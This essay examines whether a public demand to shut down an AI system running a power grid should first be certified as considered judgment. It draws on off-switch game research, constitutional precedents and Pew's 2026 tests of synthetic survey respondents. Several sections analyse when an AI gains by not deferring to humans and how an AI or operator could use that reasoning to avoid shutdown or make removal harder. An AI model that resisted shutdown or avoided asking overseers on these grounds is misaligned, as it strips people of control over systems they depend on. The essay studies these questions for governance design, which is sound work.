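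Campaigns can coach supporters differently for each indicator. They can circulate quiz answers and lists of arguments, and tell supporters to choose "shut it down" whatever the wording and to repeat the answer if the interviewer calls again. Flechtner provides some evidence that discussions can score well without much shared reasoning. Groups of five AI models held 1,980 discussions of topics from citizens' assemblies. Their discussions were about as good as people's by the usual standards, but their scores on the Deliberative Reason Index improved only slightly, and mostly on the less ethically contested topics. If models can produce well-justified, respectful talk, a campaign could have them write speeches for its supporters to learn.

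Coaching people for the quiz isn't always cheating. If the quiz has hundreds of possible questions about the grid and nobody knows which will come up, people may have to learn how the grid works to pass. A campaign that taught them this would make its own demand more considered.

The steward's supporters have the opposite incentive, which is to fail the quiz. Suppose 70% of the public want a shutdown and 30% want to keep the steward. The body requires 60% of the public to pass, and 65% of each group would pass if they answered honestly. If just over a quarter of the supporters who could pass gave wrong answers on purpose, the pass rate would fall below 60%. The body could test only people who want a shutdown, but then the steward's supporters could pretend to want one too.

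Secret questions and random samples would make both tactics harder. But if the questions and scoring stay secret, the public can't check whether the body fairly scored a demand that failed the test.

### When an AI gains by deferring to people who make mistakes

The steward's own incentives in the off-switch game also depend on how often people are wrong. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what acting and deferring are worth when the human sometimes errs. If the AI is confident to degree c that an action is good, the action is worth G if it is good and costs L if it is bad, and the human judges correctly with probability h, then

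$$\text{act} = cG - (1-c)L, \qquad \text{defer} = c\,h\,G - (1-c)(1-h)L$$

and switching off is worth 0. (Their theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.)

Suppose the steward wants to reroute power. Rerouting is worth +10 if it works and −200 if it cuts off the hospitals, and people judge such plans correctly 80% of the time.

| Steward's confidence | Act | Defer | Best choice |
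|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −32 | −1.6 | Switch off |
| 90% | −11 | 3.2 | Defer |
| 99% | 7.9 | 7.52 | Act |

Deferring to people is best when the steward's confidence in a plan is between about 83% and 98.8%. Below that range, even a plan people have approved is too dangerous. Above it, the steward expects people to block more good plans than disastrous ones.

But the steward's confidence may be wrong. If it is 99% sure and should be, deferring leaves the public only 0.38 worse off than acting would. If it is 99% sure but should be 90% sure, acting leaves the public 14.2 worse off than deferring would. Deferring is therefore the better policy if there is more than about a 2.6% chance that the steward is overconfident in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that an AI will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

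The result also depends on which mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. If people still blocked a fifth of the good plans but almost never approved a disaster, deferring at 99% confidence would be worth 7.92, slightly more than acting. Wängberg and colleagues' model allows for any pattern of mistakes. That includes the panics an override rule is meant to guard against, in which people may judge worst when the stakes are highest.

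Suppose certification reduces the share of good plans that the public stops from 20% to 10%, but also blocks some justified demands, so that the public stops 60% of bad plans instead of 80%. When the steward is 99% confident, deferring to the certified public is worth 8.11, more than acting. When it is 90% confident, deferring is worth 0.1, compared with 3.2 without certification. Certification gives a confident steward a reason to obey, but it removes most of the value of human control when the steward is less sure and people most need to be able to stop it.

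### When the AI and the public know different things

These calculations assume that the person at the switch knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may do better by not deferring to a human, even a perfectly rational one.

In their example, an AI has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs from running the code are:

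| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The AI does better if it asks only about new code and runs old code immediately, because the worst result of running old code is a harmless failure. This policy is worth 1.75.

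Garber and colleagues found cases where giving a human more information made an AI defer less, although the AI can always defer if the human knows everything the AI knows. Letting the AI send the human more messages could have the same effect. So even if briefings made the public better informed about the steward, they wouldn't necessarily give the steward more reason to obey.

In these games the AI and the human want the same thing, so both gain when the AI doesn't ask. A steward whose goals differed from the public's could use the same argument as an excuse not to ask. The model also includes only one decision and no penalty for asking.

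*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also shows the danger of an AI being too certain what people want. In 1,000 simulated cases, an AI learned a person's tastes from 30 unreliable comparisons. An AI that kept only its single best estimate never deferred to the person. An AI must have some doubt to defer, but even then it may not defer if the person makes too many mistakes.

If asking causes any loss, an AI with no doubt won't defer even to a perfectly rational person. Certification could make that loss large. In the rerouting example, if a month of surveys left the public worse off by more than 3.2, a steward with 90% confidence would do better to switch itself off than to wait for the verdict. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the game.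 The goal is an AI that doesn't block the instruction or cause its own shutdown, and that still does its job the rest of the time.

### How costs and reversibility should set the threshold

How sure the body needs to be depends on what each error would cost. Böttcher and Felder use a rule that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed for doctors in the 1970s, which is to treat a patient when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. For an override rule, let A be the harm of a false acceptance and R the harm of a false rejection. The body should certify a demand when the probability that it is considered is greater than

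$$\frac{A}{A+R}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the demand in the first example passes at 70%. If false acceptance is four times as bad as false rejection, the threshold is 80% and the same demand fails.

A suspension that the public can reverse should therefore need less evidence than a permanent shutdown. With invented costs, and assuming for simplicity that a false rejection is equally harmful in both cases:

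| | Permanent shutdown | 30-day suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a false acceptance | 60 | 5 |
| Harm of a false rejection | 20 | 20 |
| Threshold | 75% | 20% |

A single test with the error rates in the first example could never justify a permanent shutdown, because a demand that passed would have only a 70% chance of reflecting considered judgment. Passing three of four indicators would be enough, even if the indicators were linked as in the earlier example, because the chance would then be 81%.

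Before any testing, the 30% chance that a demand is considered is already above the threshold for a suspension. A free and instant test would still help, because the body could refuse a demand that failed, which would have only a 9% chance of being considered. But it would reduce the expected harm by only about 1.8 on this scale. If waiting for the result would do more harm than that, the body should suspend the steward first and test the demand afterwards.

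The best way to combine indicators also depends on the stakes. In Böttcher and Felder's medical examples, requiring a majority of three tests was the best rule under a wide range of conditions for bowel cancer, but almost never for prostate cancer. An override rule could require most of the indicators for a permanent shutdown and only one for a suspension.

Reversibility matters for the steward's choices too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a penalty to Garber and colleagues' game for any opening move that permanently removes future options. That penalty would apply to a steward that dismantled the manual controls while the body was still counting answers, even if the grid ran better as a result.

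The threshold for a suspension can be low only if someone else can run the grid for 30 days. If nobody can, suspending the steward in January might kill more people than the blackout did, and those deaths would be as permanent as any shutdown. The harm of a false acceptance could then rise from 5 to 60, and the threshold from 20% to 75%. A country that wants to be able to suspend its steward on modest evidence has to keep its engineers in practice at running the grid while the steward is working well.

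## Whether a public should have to prove its judgment is considered

Democracies today don't make voters show that they have thought about an issue before their votes count. But many make it harder to change something fundamental than to pass an ordinary law, by requiring a delay, a second vote, a larger majority or a public review. None of these requirements involves scoring anyone's thinking. If they can prevent most decisions made in panic, a country with an AI steward may not need a body to certify that the public's judgment is considered.

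### Making people decide twice

An amendment to Denmark's constitution must pass parliament twice in the same form, with an election in between, and then win a referendum. The election lets voters replace the politicians who proposed the change, and the months between votes give a sudden mood time to fade.

The referendum also requires support from a minimum share of the whole electorate, which was 45% in 1939. That year a plan to replace parliament's upper house won 92% of the votes but only 44.5% of the electorate, so it failed. Denmark didn't get a new constitution until 1953, and it lowered the requirement to 40%.

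The rule did not require anyone to judge how carefully Danes had thought about the plan, but it counted everyone who stayed at home as an opponent, including people who assumed the plan would pass. Under the 1939 rule, if turnout was 60%, 70% of voters could demand that the steward be shut down and still lose, because they would make up only 42% of the electorate.

The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman argues that a people can change its fundamental law without following the formal procedure. In *We the People: Foundations* (1991), he separates ordinary politics, to which most citizens pay little attention, from rare periods in which "the People" speak. To claim to speak for them, a movement must persuade an extraordinary number of citizens to take its proposal more seriously than they usually take politics, give its opponents a fair chance to organise, and keep winning majority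 support as people repeatedly debate the proposal.

Ackerman doesn't assign any single office to check these conditions. One of his main examples is the New Deal. The Supreme Court struck down much of President Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme in 1935 and 1936, voters re-elected him by a landslide, and from 1937 the Court upheld similar laws. On Ackerman's account, the Court's resistance forced Americans to consider what they wanted, and later elections confirmed their answer. But Roosevelt said little about the Court in his 1936 campaign, so it is hard to know how many voters meant to endorse a constitutional change. Scholars still argue about this, and a country deciding whether to keep its steward would need an answer sooner.

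Part of the New Deal example could still be useful. An institution could refuse the public's first demand and explain why, but it would have to give way if the public repeated the demand after hearing the explanation.

### Canada's test of a clear majority

Canada has a law under which politicians judge whether voters meant what they voted for. In 1995, Quebec voted to stay in Canada, with 50.5% of the vote. The Supreme Court later said that the rest of the country would have to negotiate over secession only if a clear majority voted to secede on a clear question, and in 2000 parliament wrote this requirement into law as the Clarity Act.

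Justice Canada's *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (2000) gives the House of Commons 30 days to decide whether a province's question on independence is clear. The House can't accept a question that only seeks a mandate to negotiate, or one that mixes independence with other arrangements. After the vote, the House decides whether the majority is clear, taking into account its size, the turnout and anything else it considers relevant. The Act sets no percentage for a clear majority and no deadline for this second decision.

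Other countries have set a number in advance. Montenegro, for example, required 55% for independence in 2006 and got 55.5%. In *The Clarity Act*, Dion (2026) defends Canada's approach, which he sponsored as a minister. He argues that a bare majority can't justify a decision as serious and irreversible as secession, and that the majority has to last through long negotiations. For Dion, a large majority is partly evidence that support will last. If 70% want something, support can fall by 15 points and still be a majority, which isn't true of 51%.

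Parliament has never applied the Act. It came close in October 2026, when Alberta asked its voters whether to remain in Canada or begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the Act didn't cover this vote. According to Swissinfo's *Canadá no podrá aplicar la ley para validar la consulta de Alberta*, this was because the question was about starting a process, not about secession itself. The steward's opponents could use the same gap by demanding that officials "begin preparing" for a shutdown.

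With most areas counted, 75% of Alberta voters had chosen to remain in Canada, according to KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). Some of the other 25% said they wanted to express frustration with the federal government, not to leave.

The two answers also had different legal effects. Before the vote, Fluker (2026) explained in *2026 Referendum* that a majority for remaining would bind Alberta's government, but a majority for starting the process wouldn't. He also thought the government had completely failed to give voters the information they needed on any of the ten ballot questions. Even so, nobody had to establish that the 75% were well informed, because they had voted to leave things as they were.

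Separatists in Quebec reject the whole idea. Christine Normandin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the Act lets outsiders tell voters that a question is "not clear enough for you to understand" (Western Standard, *BUTT OUT*). She also argues that 50% plus one is a clear majority, because parliament passes laws that way. In 2026 her party introduced a bill to repeal the Act. Under its text, which Pellerin reproduces in *For clarity's sake*, the decision on Quebec's future belongs to the Québécois nation.

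Dion can answer Normandin in a way that a certifying body could not. Secession divides a country whose other citizens had no vote, and it requires the federal government to give up its responsibilities to the people who are leaving. The other citizens therefore have their own reason to ask whether the province's voters really want to leave. When a public shuts down its own steward, most of the people affected have had a vote, though a neighbouring country on the same power grid might have a claim comparable to that of the other citizens.

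People who want a change sometimes choose to wait. The Parti Québécois won power in October 2026 and has promised to hold a referendum on independence, but only after the current American presidential term ends. Its leader wrote that the issue needs an "informed and calm debate", according to The National Wales' *Quebec independence back on agenda after PQ election win* (2026). Waiting also suits the party, since support for independence has fallen to about 30%.

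### Reviews that inform a decision

Since 2010, Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has had randomly selected voters study some of the state's ballot measures. About two dozen panelists question campaigners and experts for several days, then write a short statement of their findings, with arguments for and against the measure. The state prints the statement in the official voters' pamphlet.

In the first official year, one panel considered Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail time for repeat drunk drivers. Of the panel's 24 members, 21 opposed the measure, but 57% of voters approved it. John Gastil and colleagues found in a survey experiment that people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure, so the result might have been closer if more voters had read it. If the panel had been a certifying body, its 21 opposing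 votes could have stopped the measure.

A Mongolian law of February 2017 requires a deliberative poll before parliament amends certain parts of the constitution, including those on parliament, the president and the prime minister, as ConstitutionNet's *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* explains. The Asia Foundation, which helped introduce deliberative polling in Mongolia, says the last amendments before this law, in 2000, were unpopular partly because parliament had made them quickly and with little discussion.

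Before a February 2023 poll in Mongolia, an independent Deliberative Council screened nearly 1,100 suggestions from experts, the public and civil society. According to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*, two proposals that won very high support became the basis for an amendment. One was to enlarge parliament, which then grew from 76 seats to 126.

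Mongolia's law restrains politicians, who have to consult a deliberating public before they change the rules that govern their own power, though parliament still makes the final decision. An override rule that required a certificate would restrain the public instead.

### The case for a certificate

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to have their lives upended by incompetent decisions. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence, which wrongs the defendant even if the verdict happens to be right. A patient whose ventilator fails after a panicked shutdown could make the same complaint about the electorate, and reversing the decision later would not help that patient.

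But Brennan's principle applies to everyone who has power over the patient, including the officials who installed the steward, the company that runs it and the certifying body. The override rule tests only the public. Knowing more than the public also doesn't by itself give anyone a right to overrule it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objects to a would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

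Manipulation is another reason to want a certificate. A foreign government might fake a log showing that the steward cut off the hospital on purpose, and most of the 70% might believe it. *Federalist* No. 63, a 1788 essay usually attributed to James Madison, warns that people misled by "interested men" may demand measures they will later regret. Its remedy was a senate that could delay such measures until people had recovered their judgment, but it didn't propose that senators measure whether they had.

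Courts can also look for manipulation in a campaign without examining voters' thinking. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports described a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate, and the country voted again in May 2025. Soon after the annulment, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. A body that blocked a shutdown because of a fake log should likewise have to publish its evidence that the log was fake. Voters could then consider that evidence in a new vote.

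The political theorist Robert Dahl made "enlightened understanding" of the issues one of his criteria for a democracy, as *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* notes. This criterion requires that citizens have adequate and equal opportunities to work out what they want in the time available before a decision is due. If they don't have those opportunities, the state has failed them. A certificate might seem to respect people by acting on what they would want after reflection, but refusing to count their votes would be a strange way to make up for that failure. Dahl also held that we should presume adults to be the best judges of their own interests unless someone makes a compelling case that they aren't. On that view, the burden would be on the body to prove that the 70% were panicking.

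### The case against

In 1952 Kenneth May proved a theorem that shows what a certificate gives up. When there are two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result for every possible set of votes, even if the result is a tie.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
- If the vote is tied and one person moves towards an option, that option wins.

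Requiring a certificate for a shutdown, but not for keeping the steward, breaks the third condition. If 70% vote for a shutdown and the body refuses to certify it, the other 30% get what they want without anyone asking how carefully they thought.

The body could require a certificate from both sides. But if neither side passed, the steward would still have to be either on or off, and whoever wrote the rule would have chosen which. Defenders can reply that constitutions often favour the existing arrangement, as Denmark's does. This is fair where the existing arrangement protects people's rights or gives them stability, but favouring a system that has just cut power to a hospital needs a separate argument.

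Thomas Christiano objects to any ranking of people's judgment. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people disagree about who judges well and tend to favour people like themselves. He concludes that a society can show its members that it treats them as equals only by giving them an equal say. A defender of certification could answer that the certifying body assesses the public as a whole and ranks nobody. That answer fails if the test favours one group's way of arguing, as the grades at EuroPolis may have done.

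Officials have also used tests of competence as a pretext for keeping Black citizens from voting. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to be able to read a section of it, or to understand or interpret one that an official read aloud. The official chose the section and judged the answer. Louisiana adopted literacy and property tests in 1898 but exempted men who could vote before 1867, along with their sons and grandsons, which covered most white men. The number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Congress suspended such tests in much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationwide.

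The certifying body would have the same two powers as the official in Mississippi, choosing the questions and marking the answers. The override rule would exempt one side, as Louisiana's law did. But a certificate wouldn't remove anyone from the electoral roll, and Brennan would say that Louisiana's officials never meant to measure competence. Publishing the questions afterwards and letting both sides appoint markers would reduce the risk of abuse.

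Delay can defeat a demand without anyone rejecting it. Canada's House of Commons has no deadline for ruling on a majority, so it could leave a province waiting indefinitely. The steward's operator would gain from every month of testing, as protesters went back to work and more hospitals connected to the system. A deadline would help if missing it made the demand take effect automatically. If the body could instead refuse any demand it hadn't finished testing, it would have a reason to work slowly.

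### Whether a few hundred people can answer for everyone

If the certifying body relies on a deliberative poll, a few hundred people may decide whether a choice made by millions takes effect. South Korea's government let 471 people decide the future of two reactors, but they weren't overruling a majority that had already voted.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that when deliberation changes participants' minds, it also separates them from the people they are supposed to represent. Suppose support for a shutdown falls to 45% among 500 participants while 70% of the country still wants one. The participants would be asking everyone else to defer to a conclusion most of them don't share, reached in a discussion they didn't take part in.

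Fishkin and his co-authors reply in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* that the sample represents the people left out because it shows what they would think under good conditions. They add that news coverage could spread the participants' reasons, but concede that hearing about a discussion may have little effect when an issue is highly polarised. They put more hope in letting everyone deliberate. Ackerman and Fishkin proposed in 2004 that Americans meet in small groups across the country on a "Deliberation Day" before each presidential election, and software that moderates online groups could now make deliberation on that scale cheaper.

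A claim about what the public would think is a forecast, and Lafont could accept that it is accurate and still deny that it binds anyone. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a stronger defence of small assemblies, arguing that a randomly chosen assembly can have authority of its own because everyone has an equal chance of being selected. That equal chance may justify letting an assembly make a law. It is a less convincing justification when an assembly refuses to let people take back power they handed to an AI system, because most of those who want it back will never be selected.

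Oregon's approach avoids the problem by leaving the decision to voters. If 500 people changed their minds about the steward for good reasons, they could publish those reasons before a national vote. If voters still chose a shutdown, they would at least have heard the case against it.

A refusal also has to be acceptable to the people who lose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to encourage this with 181 online workers. Some explored a display of other people's views on policies such as a higher minimum wage, with recordings of those people describing their own experiences. All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, and those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more.

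The certifying body could use such a display to explain a refusal. But the display might also make a wrongful refusal easier to accept. Losing a hypothetical vote on wages is also very different from having to keep a steward one fears. Some scholars doubt that citizens' panels help with trust at all. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, argues that they are not a way to restore it.

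### Superintelligence and the burden of proof

The *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers rather than the public. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI, launched the statement in October 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the statement calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

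| Rule | Who has to win support | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Override rule with a certificate | People who want the steward stopped | The steward carries on |
| Statement on Superintelligence | People who want to build superintelligence | Nobody builds it |
| Alberta's 2026 referendum | People who want to start the process of separation | Alberta stays in Canada |

Under the Statement, opponents of superintelligence don't have to show that they have thought about it, and a panicked public could keep the prohibition in place. The best defence of this is that a country can still build the technology after waiting, but may be unable to undo the result once it has built it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

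That defence doesn't settle who should have the burden of proof once a steward is running a grid, because people could die whether the steward stays on or is turned off. But it does suggest that the burden should depend on which mistake is harder to reverse, not just on who wants a change.

The Statement doesn't specify how much buy-in counts as "strong" or who would measure it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% of Americans opposed anyone ever building superhuman AI. If they never changed their minds, buy-in could not exceed 70%, and a threshold of 75% would amount to a permanent ban.

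Companies could also try to manufacture public support. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi quotes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who remembers hearing at the company that "we need to sell the public on AGI" or people wouldn't let OpenAI build it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If advertising could produce the required majority, the indicators of considered judgment would matter as much for a decision to build an AI as for a decision to stop one.

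Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under a prohibition that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe, and he worried about the global power needed to enforce it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. Tegmark's reply works for a petition, whose purpose is to show how many people object, but a law setting out when a steward must obey would need the definitions.

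The Statement also raises the question of how the steward got its power. It seems unfair to test whether the 70% who want the steward gone have thought about it if nobody tested the 52% who approved it after a campaign paid for by its manufacturer. Defenders of the test could say that removing the steward now is riskier than never having installed it, since the country now depends on it. But the operator could then make the steward harder to remove just by connecting more hospitals to it.

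### A quick pause and a slower removal

A graded rule would ask for more when a decision is harder to reverse, in line with the earlier calculation that a suspension needs much less evidence than a permanent shutdown. It could look like this:

| Step | Who decides | What happens to the steward |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Engineers on duty | Off for up to three days |
| Pause | A simple majority in a national vote | Off for 30 days |
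| Longer suspension | A second majority, after a citizens' panel publishes its findings | Off for up to six months |
| Removal | Majorities in two votes on the same question, six months apart | Off for good |

Nobody would score the public's thinking. If support for removal fell from 70% in January to 48% in July, the second vote would fail. If support fell only to 62%, the demand would succeed even if many supporters were merely stubborn, a weakness that ordinary elections share.

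The pause might come too late, because few countries could hold a national vote within days of an accident, especially during a blackout. An opinion poll would be faster, but whoever wrote the question could influence whether the pause happened. Parliament could vote within hours if the country were willing to let its representatives start a pause. The emergency stop is even faster, but it depends on engineers, some of whom might want the steward's work for themselves.

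A majority could also turn the pause into a removal by repeating it. Twelve pauses in a row would keep the steward off for almost a year, even if support never rose above 51%. If the rule allowed only one pause every six months, the public couldn't stop the steward after a second accident within that time. The rule could make an exception for new accidents, but then somebody would have to decide whether a second power cut was a new accident or part of the old one.

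The steward's default status at the end of a pause matters just as much. Imagine that on day 30, 45% want it removed, 40% want it restarted and 15% haven't decided. The steward comes back on if the rule is to restart it unless a majority objects, but stays off if restarting it requires a majority. The country should choose this default before any accident, when nobody knows which side it will help.

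Some countries would want a larger majority for removal, such as 60%. That would protect a useful steward from a narrow and perhaps temporary majority, but if 58% voted to remove the steward in January and again in July, the other 42% could keep it in charge of everyone's electricity. Requiring two simple majorities seems fairer, because a lasting majority can eventually win.

The second vote should go ahead on schedule even if the operator repairs the steward after the first. The operator might argue, sometimes correctly, that the public has never judged the repaired version. But if every repair restarted the wait for the second vote, the operator could avoid that vote for as long as it kept making repairs. It can instead cite the repairs as a reason to keep the steward.

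A 30-day pause with human engineers in charge would give people some experience of how well the grid runs without the steward, which no briefing can provide. But if the pause fell in a mild April, they would learn little about how the grid would run in January. The operator might also hand over the controls slowly or badly to make the engineers look incompetent, so independent inspectors would have to watch the handover.

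The country could also remove the steward without destroying it. If it kept the steward's software and records in secure storage, a later majority could bring the steward back, and the case for a very high standard would apply mainly to deleting them. The steward would still become less useful each year in storage, as engineers rebuilt the grid without it.

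## How accurately AI can measure public judgment

Two national votes six months apart would show whether a demand for removal lasted, but a country that feared its steward might want an answer sooner. AI could interview people and grade their arguments much faster than human researchers can. It could also skip the interviews and predict people's answers, or even what they would conclude after a weekend of deliberation. If the certifying body uses a separate AI with no stake in the result, only accuracy matters. Current evidence supports using AI to read what real people have said, but gives much less reason to trust its predictions.

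### Reading what people said

*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* explains that the Discourse Quality Index needs trained human coders, so most studies cover only a few thousand speeches. At two minutes per statement, one coder would need more than five working weeks to code the 6,232 statements that Goyal and colleagues analysed.

Goyal and colleagues used AI models instead, and checked how well one of them could tell whether a statement supported a proposal, opposed it or was neutral. Four graduate students independently labelled 40 of the statements. All four agreed on only 15. A common measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, allows for the matches that luck would produce:

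$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P<sub>o</sub> is how often two people give the same label, and P<sub>e</sub> is how often they would do so by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students scored 0.40. If they would match by chance 40% of the time, that score means two students gave the same label about 64% of the time.

The researchers then set aside one student's label, took the consensus of the other three, and checked whether the student or the AI was closer to it. Across 160 such comparisons, the AI was at least as close as the student 94% of the time. That figure includes ties, which are common with only three labels, but the AI was also closer significantly more often than the student was.

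On a small sample, the AI could recognise a speaker's position at least as well as a graduate student. Judging how well someone argues is harder. The original index's coders agreed on the level of justification for only 73% of speeches, and where people disagree this much, there is no clear right answer for an AI to match.

Small errors also matter when the body turns thousands of readings into one percentage. Suppose 70% of the people interviewed support a shutdown, and the AI misreads one person in ten on each side. It will report 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. Interviewing more people won't fix this, but the body can correct the figure if it knows the error rate e:

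$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

To estimate the error rate e, human coders could read a few hundred randomly chosen interviews. They would have to check each side separately, because the AI may misread one side more often than the other. For example, if 70% of people want a shutdown and the AI misreads a fifth of them, perhaps because angry people are often sarcastic, but misreads nobody on the other side, it would report that 56% want a shutdown. Correcting for the average error rate of 14% would raise this only to 58%.

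*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and compared 18 AI models' summaries of them. A model trained to judge such summaries matched people's own judgments more closely than general-purpose models did. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. If three engineers among 50,000 callers report that the grid's manual controls no longer work, a summary of what most callers think could easily omit their report, and the body might approve a shutdown that nobody can carry out safely.

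An AI can also apply a scoring guide correctly and still miss what the guide leaves out. Flechtner graded the AI models' discussions with an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which runs from 0 to 4. The discussions scored 2.94, almost the same as the 2.98 for people at EuroPolis. Someone relying on such a score therefore couldn't detect a campaign's AI-written speeches.

### Pew's test of synthetic respondents

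Synthetic respondents are AI-generated answers used in place of real people's. In September 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a large test of such answers.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how researchers created a "digital twin" of each person they included from three 2026 surveys. They included 6,700 people from the January survey, 3,398 from March and 4,981 from April. They gave an AI model each person's age, education, county, religious attendance, recent votes and other details, along with 71 items from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, added notes on what an expert might infer about the person. The twin then answered the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view. In the main test, the twins ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6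 at a low reasoning setting.

Across nearly 300 questions, the AI results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The average difference was more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. By comparison, the sampling error for 6,700 real people is about one point. Adding more twins would reduce sampling error but not the model's mistakes about what people think. A 12-point error could make 70% support for a shutdown look like 58% or 82%.

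The errors averaged about 16 points for Republicans, 15 for Black adults, 14 for Democrats and 12.5 for White adults. An AI poll might therefore come close on the national figure but still be badly wrong about residents of the district that lost power.

The twins also agreed with each other too much. Nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins answered that China gained more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real people. If the body relied on twins, it could mistake a divided public for an almost unanimous one.

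### Whether a better model would solve the problem

The 12-point average doesn't show the best AI can do. Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, and higher reasoning settings might have improved its predictions. Pew Research Center notes that asking a model to estimate the public's overall answer is generally more accurate than simulating individuals, but it chose twins anyway to see where the predictions went wrong.

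The choice of model also affected the kind of error. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Opus with GPT-5.1 on the January survey. Their average errors were similar, at 11.4 and 13.3 points respectively, but GPT-5.1 tended to favour the ends of a scale and Opus the middle.

| View | US adults | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
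| There are clear solutions to most of the country's big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |

On each question, one model was almost exactly right and the other was about 30 points off. Averaging them would give 85% and 41%, both off by about 15 points. The body couldn't know which model was right without also surveying real people.

Some earlier results were more encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,000 people whose digital twins, built from interviews, reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin gets right, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin with a relative accuracy of 85% gets 68% right. That is impressive for predicting individuals, but the survey totals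 could still be far off if most of the errors leaned the same way.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, found in an early test that AI models estimated Donald Trump's approval rating to within about four points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that the models did badly on questions pollsters ask less often. The company later tried to build the strongest method it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes that this method worked for overall results on a few prominent partisan questions and failed on almost everything else. Verasight has a commercial reason to prefer this conclusion, but Pew's test also supports it.

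### Why a sudden demand is hard to predict

A demand to shut down the steward a week after an accident would be new, closely tied to events and poorly covered by earlier surveys. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) shows how far the twins could miss on current events:

| View | US adults | AI respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance, January 2026 | 37% | 46% |
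| Approve of Trump's performance, April 2026 | 34% | 46% |
| Immigration officers may cover their faces at work | 38% | 17% |
| Approve of US military strikes against Iran | 36% | 48% |
| The conflict will leave the Iranian people worse off | 36% | 55% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |

The first two rows are especially worrying for an override rule. Trump's approval fell by three points while the AI estimate stayed the same. The twins' answers don't seem to have reflected his loss of support among Republicans, whose approval they overestimated by as much as 19 points. A similar AI whose data on the steward's popularity came from before the blackout could report that most people were still content even if they no longer were.

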